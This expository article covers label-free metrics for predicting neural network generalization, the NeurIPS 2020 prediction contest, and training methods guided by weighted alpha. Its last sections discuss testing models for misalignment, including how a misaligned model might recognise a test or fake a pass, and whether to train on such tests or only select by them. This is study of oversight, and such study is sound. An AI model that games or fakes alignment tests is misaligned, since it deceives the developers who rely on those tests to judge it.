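The NeurIPS contest that Martin and Mahoney analysed was an attempt at a clean validation. Jiang, Foret and colleagues announced it in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020). The organisers grouped their networks into tasks. According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), participants could tune their measures on four tasks, and the organisers used four others, which participants never saw, to decide the result.

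*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that the networks within a task differed in settings such as learning rate, batch size and number of layers, but reached roughly the same training accuracy. The organisers scored each measure by conditional mutual information, which is how much information the measure gives about the generalization gap beyond what certain hyperparameters already give. A measure that only counted layers would score zero whenever depth was one of those hyperparameters. This guards against the problem with the five ResNets, where counting layers worked as well as any metric.

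The winning measure combined how neatly the hidden layers cluster their inputs with the network's accuracy on blended training images. It needed training labels, so it was not strictly label-free. The organisers later published the networks from all the tasks, and one team that used them produced eleven measures. The four formerly hidden tasks are no longer a held-out test for anyone who uses them to select the best of several measures.

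A clean validation for tuning would take four steps:

1. Fix the metric completely, including its direction, its cut-off and the way it combines layers.
2. Collect networks that nobody used to develop the metric, in groups that resemble real tuning runs, with the same training data and different settings.
3. Let the metric pick one network from each group.
4. Only then open the labels. Compare the accuracy of each pick with that of the best network in its group, and with that of the network a small validation set would have picked.

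The last step needs a fresh test set. A metric could still save labels overall, since thousands of developers might rely on one validation. But researchers would have to repeat the validation as training methods change, because weighted alpha ranked older image classifiers well but failed on many current ones.

### Better scores without better networks

A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture as a frog with 100% confidence has an accuracy of 10%. If two training runs both produce this classifier, they never disagree, so the disagreement method estimates their error rate at zero. Their average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 100%. Checking the predictions against a few labelled pictures would reveal the fault.

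Milder versions of this failure are harder to notice. Suppose a developer compares two settings on a two-class problem by how often two training runs with the same setting disagree. With the first setting, each run is wrong on 10% of inputs and half of its errors are shared, so the runs disagree on 10% of inputs. With the second, each run is wrong on 12% of inputs and three quarters of its errors are shared, so the runs disagree on 6%. The developer picks the second setting because its runs disagree less, although it is less accurate.

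Weighted alpha can fall without any change in the network's predictions. Many networks use units that pass on positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. For example, two layers with exponents of 3 and 4 and largest eigenvalues of 100 and 10 have a weighted alpha of 5. The rescaling changes the eigenvalues to 10,000 and 0.1, and weighted alpha drops to (3 × 4 − 4 × 1)/2 = 4. A larger factor would lower it further, without limit. Average alpha stays the same because it does not depend on the scale of the weights.

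Average alpha can mislead in other ways. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, replaced LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales a language model's internal signals, with a function that squeezes each signal into a fixed range. In the largest model, with 3.78 billion parameters and 118 million tokens of training text, this lowered average alpha from 5.44 to 4.04 and raised the share of layers in the power-law range from 63% to 92%. By the theory's standards this is a clear improvement, but validation loss was 27.9% higher. Verma's explanation is that the squeezing imposes structure on the weights that the model did not learn from the data. The loss comparison rests on three seeds and narrowly misses significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but the replacement also raised the loss at all four smaller sizes with the same amount of text. All the models were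 trained much less than is usual for their size.

A developer who kept minimising alpha would also eventually push it below the theory's optimum, which *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) puts at about 2. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) associates lower values with falling test accuracy.

Researchers measure the correlation between a label-free metric and accuracy on networks that people trained for other purposes. Using the metric to choose the best of thirty such networks stays within the range they measured. Optimising the metric further can produce networks unlike any of those, for which the correlation may no longer hold.

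### Steering training by alpha

The most direct way to optimise a metric is to add it to the training loss. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with weighted alpha in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 92.65% accuracy with no penalty, 93.04% with the weighted-alpha penalty and 93.15% with ordinary weight decay. On two smaller networks, the weighted-alpha penalty beat weight decay by about 0.2 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues warn that applying the penalty throughout training would over-regularise the network, so they propose weakening it over time or switching it off once weighted alpha is low enough.

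Later methods use alpha only to distribute training effort between layers. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, call theirs TempBalance. They treat layers with a high alpha as undertrained and layers with a low alpha as overtrained, relative to the rest of the network. Once per epoch, the program computes every layer's exponent αᵢ and sets its learning rate to

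η × [ s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)(αᵢ − α_min)/(α_max − α_min) ],

where η is the global learning rate and s₁ and s₂ are usually 0.5 and 1.5. If three layers have exponents of 2, 3 and 4 and the global rate is 0.1, their rates are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Only the differences between layers matter, so the program has no incentive to make alpha as low as possible.

*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) adjusts weight decay instead of the learning rate. Every 500 training steps, it applies stronger weight decay to the parts of a language model with a higher alpha. This lowers the high alphas and raises the low ones, so in some parts of the model alpha moves away from the values that are better according to the theory. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sets each layer's learning rate to between one and five times the global rate.

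| Method | Network | Measure | Ordinary training | Guided by alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempBalance | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | 78.31 | 78.97 |
| TempBalance | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | 78.98 | 79.89 |
| TempBalance | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 95.53 | 95.63 |
| AlphaDecay | 60 million parameters | Perplexity | 32.39 | 31.56 |
| AlphaDecay | 1 billion parameters | Perplexity | 14.66 | 14.55 |
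| *One LR Doesn't Fit All* | 1 billion parameters | Perplexity | 9.77 | 9.59 |

The AlphaDecay rows compare each method at the best of three weight decay strengths. In the 2026 work, average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 47.09% to 49.02% for the one-billion-parameter model and from 48.58% to 50.61% for a three-billion-parameter model.

These gains are small but mostly too consistent to be luck. TempBalance beat ordinary training by 0.04 to 0.93 points in all twelve combinations of network and data set in its main experiment. AlphaDecay's advantage on a 135-million-parameter model, measured with six seeds per method, was several times the variation between runs.

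It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from alpha. When Zhou and colleagues set the learning rates by the spectral norm instead of alpha, ResNet-18 did no better than with ordinary training, which suggests that alpha carries useful information there. But when the AlphaDecay team replaced alpha with the size of each module's gradients, which indicate how strongly training pushes its weights to change, they still got between half and three quarters of the improvement. In the 2026 method, the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, gets the highest learning rate whatever its alpha, and the method did worse without this exception.

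All of this work used held-out labels or text to choose among options. Zhou and colleagues used test accuracy on CIFAR-100 to compare three metrics, three ways of fitting the power law, four formulas and five ranges, and they report their main results on the same dataset. The AlphaDecay team compared its options using the same validation perplexity that it reports. For the two ResNets on CIFAR-100, picking the luckiest of ten equally good variants would add only 0.1 to 0.2 points to an average of five runs, so this selection cannot explain the whole gain on these networks. These experiments show that alpha can help a developer who also has held-out data, but they do not test whether it can replace such data.

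Before these methods appeared, Martin had objected to optimising his metrics. In the 2022 interview on Practical AI, he complained that academics only wanted to use WeightWatcher as a regulariser. He called it a coarse "engineering tool" for finding "where the cracks are", such as a layer that training has barely changed or one that compression has damaged. He did suggest acting on its results, by adjusting a layer's learning rate or freezing a layer that starts to overfit. TempBalance, which he co-authored a year later, automates the learning-rate adjustment. Zhou and colleagues stress that it does not penalise alpha directly.

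### Selecting by a test for misalignment

The difference between choosing by a metric and training on it matters most where nobody has true labels. One example is misalignment, when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers can test for it, for example by watching how a model behaves when it seems to be unobserved, but a misaligned model may still pass.

Some alignment researchers argue that developers should use such a test only to choose between finished models. Suppose that 10% of the available training ideas yield an aligned model, and that the test is correct for 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, after an average of 5.6 training runs.

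The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Suppose a small change to the weights would make any failing misaligned model pass. Training will then probably find that change, since it is easier than changing the model's goals. Nearly every model passes, so passing is no evidence of alignment, and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. This second figure is a plausible guess, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training.

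In the Delft experiment, tuning hyperparameters on test images raised test accuracy far less than training on them did. Selection can only choose among the models that training produces, whereas training can adjust millions of weights to fit those images.

Selection helps little when the test is weak and good ideas are rare. Passing a test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by how much likelier aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, and the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. Each additional independent test of the same strength would double the odds again, so passing seven would raise the chance to 56%. But if each test passed 80% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones, only about one model in 270 would pass all seven, which is far too few when every attempt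 is an expensive training run.

A published response to the argument says that keeping the test out of training is not always better. Training on a test makes it less informative, but may also produce more aligned models. If early training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than if it had used the test only for selection, even if every model then passed. This could happen if a model's values form early and persist, before it is capable enough to fake a pass. If the model learns to fake a pass first, training on the test has no benefit. The response concludes that there is no general rule, because the result depends on both the share of aligned models and how well the test can still distinguish them from misaligned ones.

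### When later ideas depend on earlier results

The 50% figure also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, but they come from the same research community and may share the same flaw. Suppose that alignment is either fairly easy, so that 19% of ideas work, or very hard, so that 1% do. If both cases are equally likely, the average is still 10%. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass even in the hard case, where a pass is nearly always false. The overall chance that the first passing model is aligned therefore falls to 38%, or to 25% if ten models have failed before it.

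Developers also learn from failures and change what they try next. They may drop approaches that produce misaligned models, which is the best use of a good test when there are many attempts, according to the response. They may also unintentionally move towards approaches that produce models good at passing the test. The table shows how these effects combine if 90% of aligned models always pass.

| Later ideas | Aligned before the test (%) | Misaligned models that pass (%) | Chance that a passing model is aligned (%) |
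|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Better at passing only | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Better at passing and more often aligned | 30 | 30 | 56 |
| No longer distinguishable by the test | 10 | 90 | 10 |

According to the original argument, real developers do search adaptively, but this is still much closer to random trial than to training on the test. The argument's support is that overfitting to validation sets is rarely severe in practice. Evidence from image benchmarks and Kaggle is consistent with this, but it concerns a different kind of error. A validation set has correct labels, so a network beats its true accuracy there only by luck on particular examples, and a larger set reduces that luck. But a misaligned model that has learned to recognise the test will also pass a longer version of it.

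A developer with two different label-free tests could use one to guide the search and save the other for the final model, like a validation set and a test set. This helps only to the extent that bad models that pass the first test fail the second, and the developer cannot measure how often that happens without true labels.
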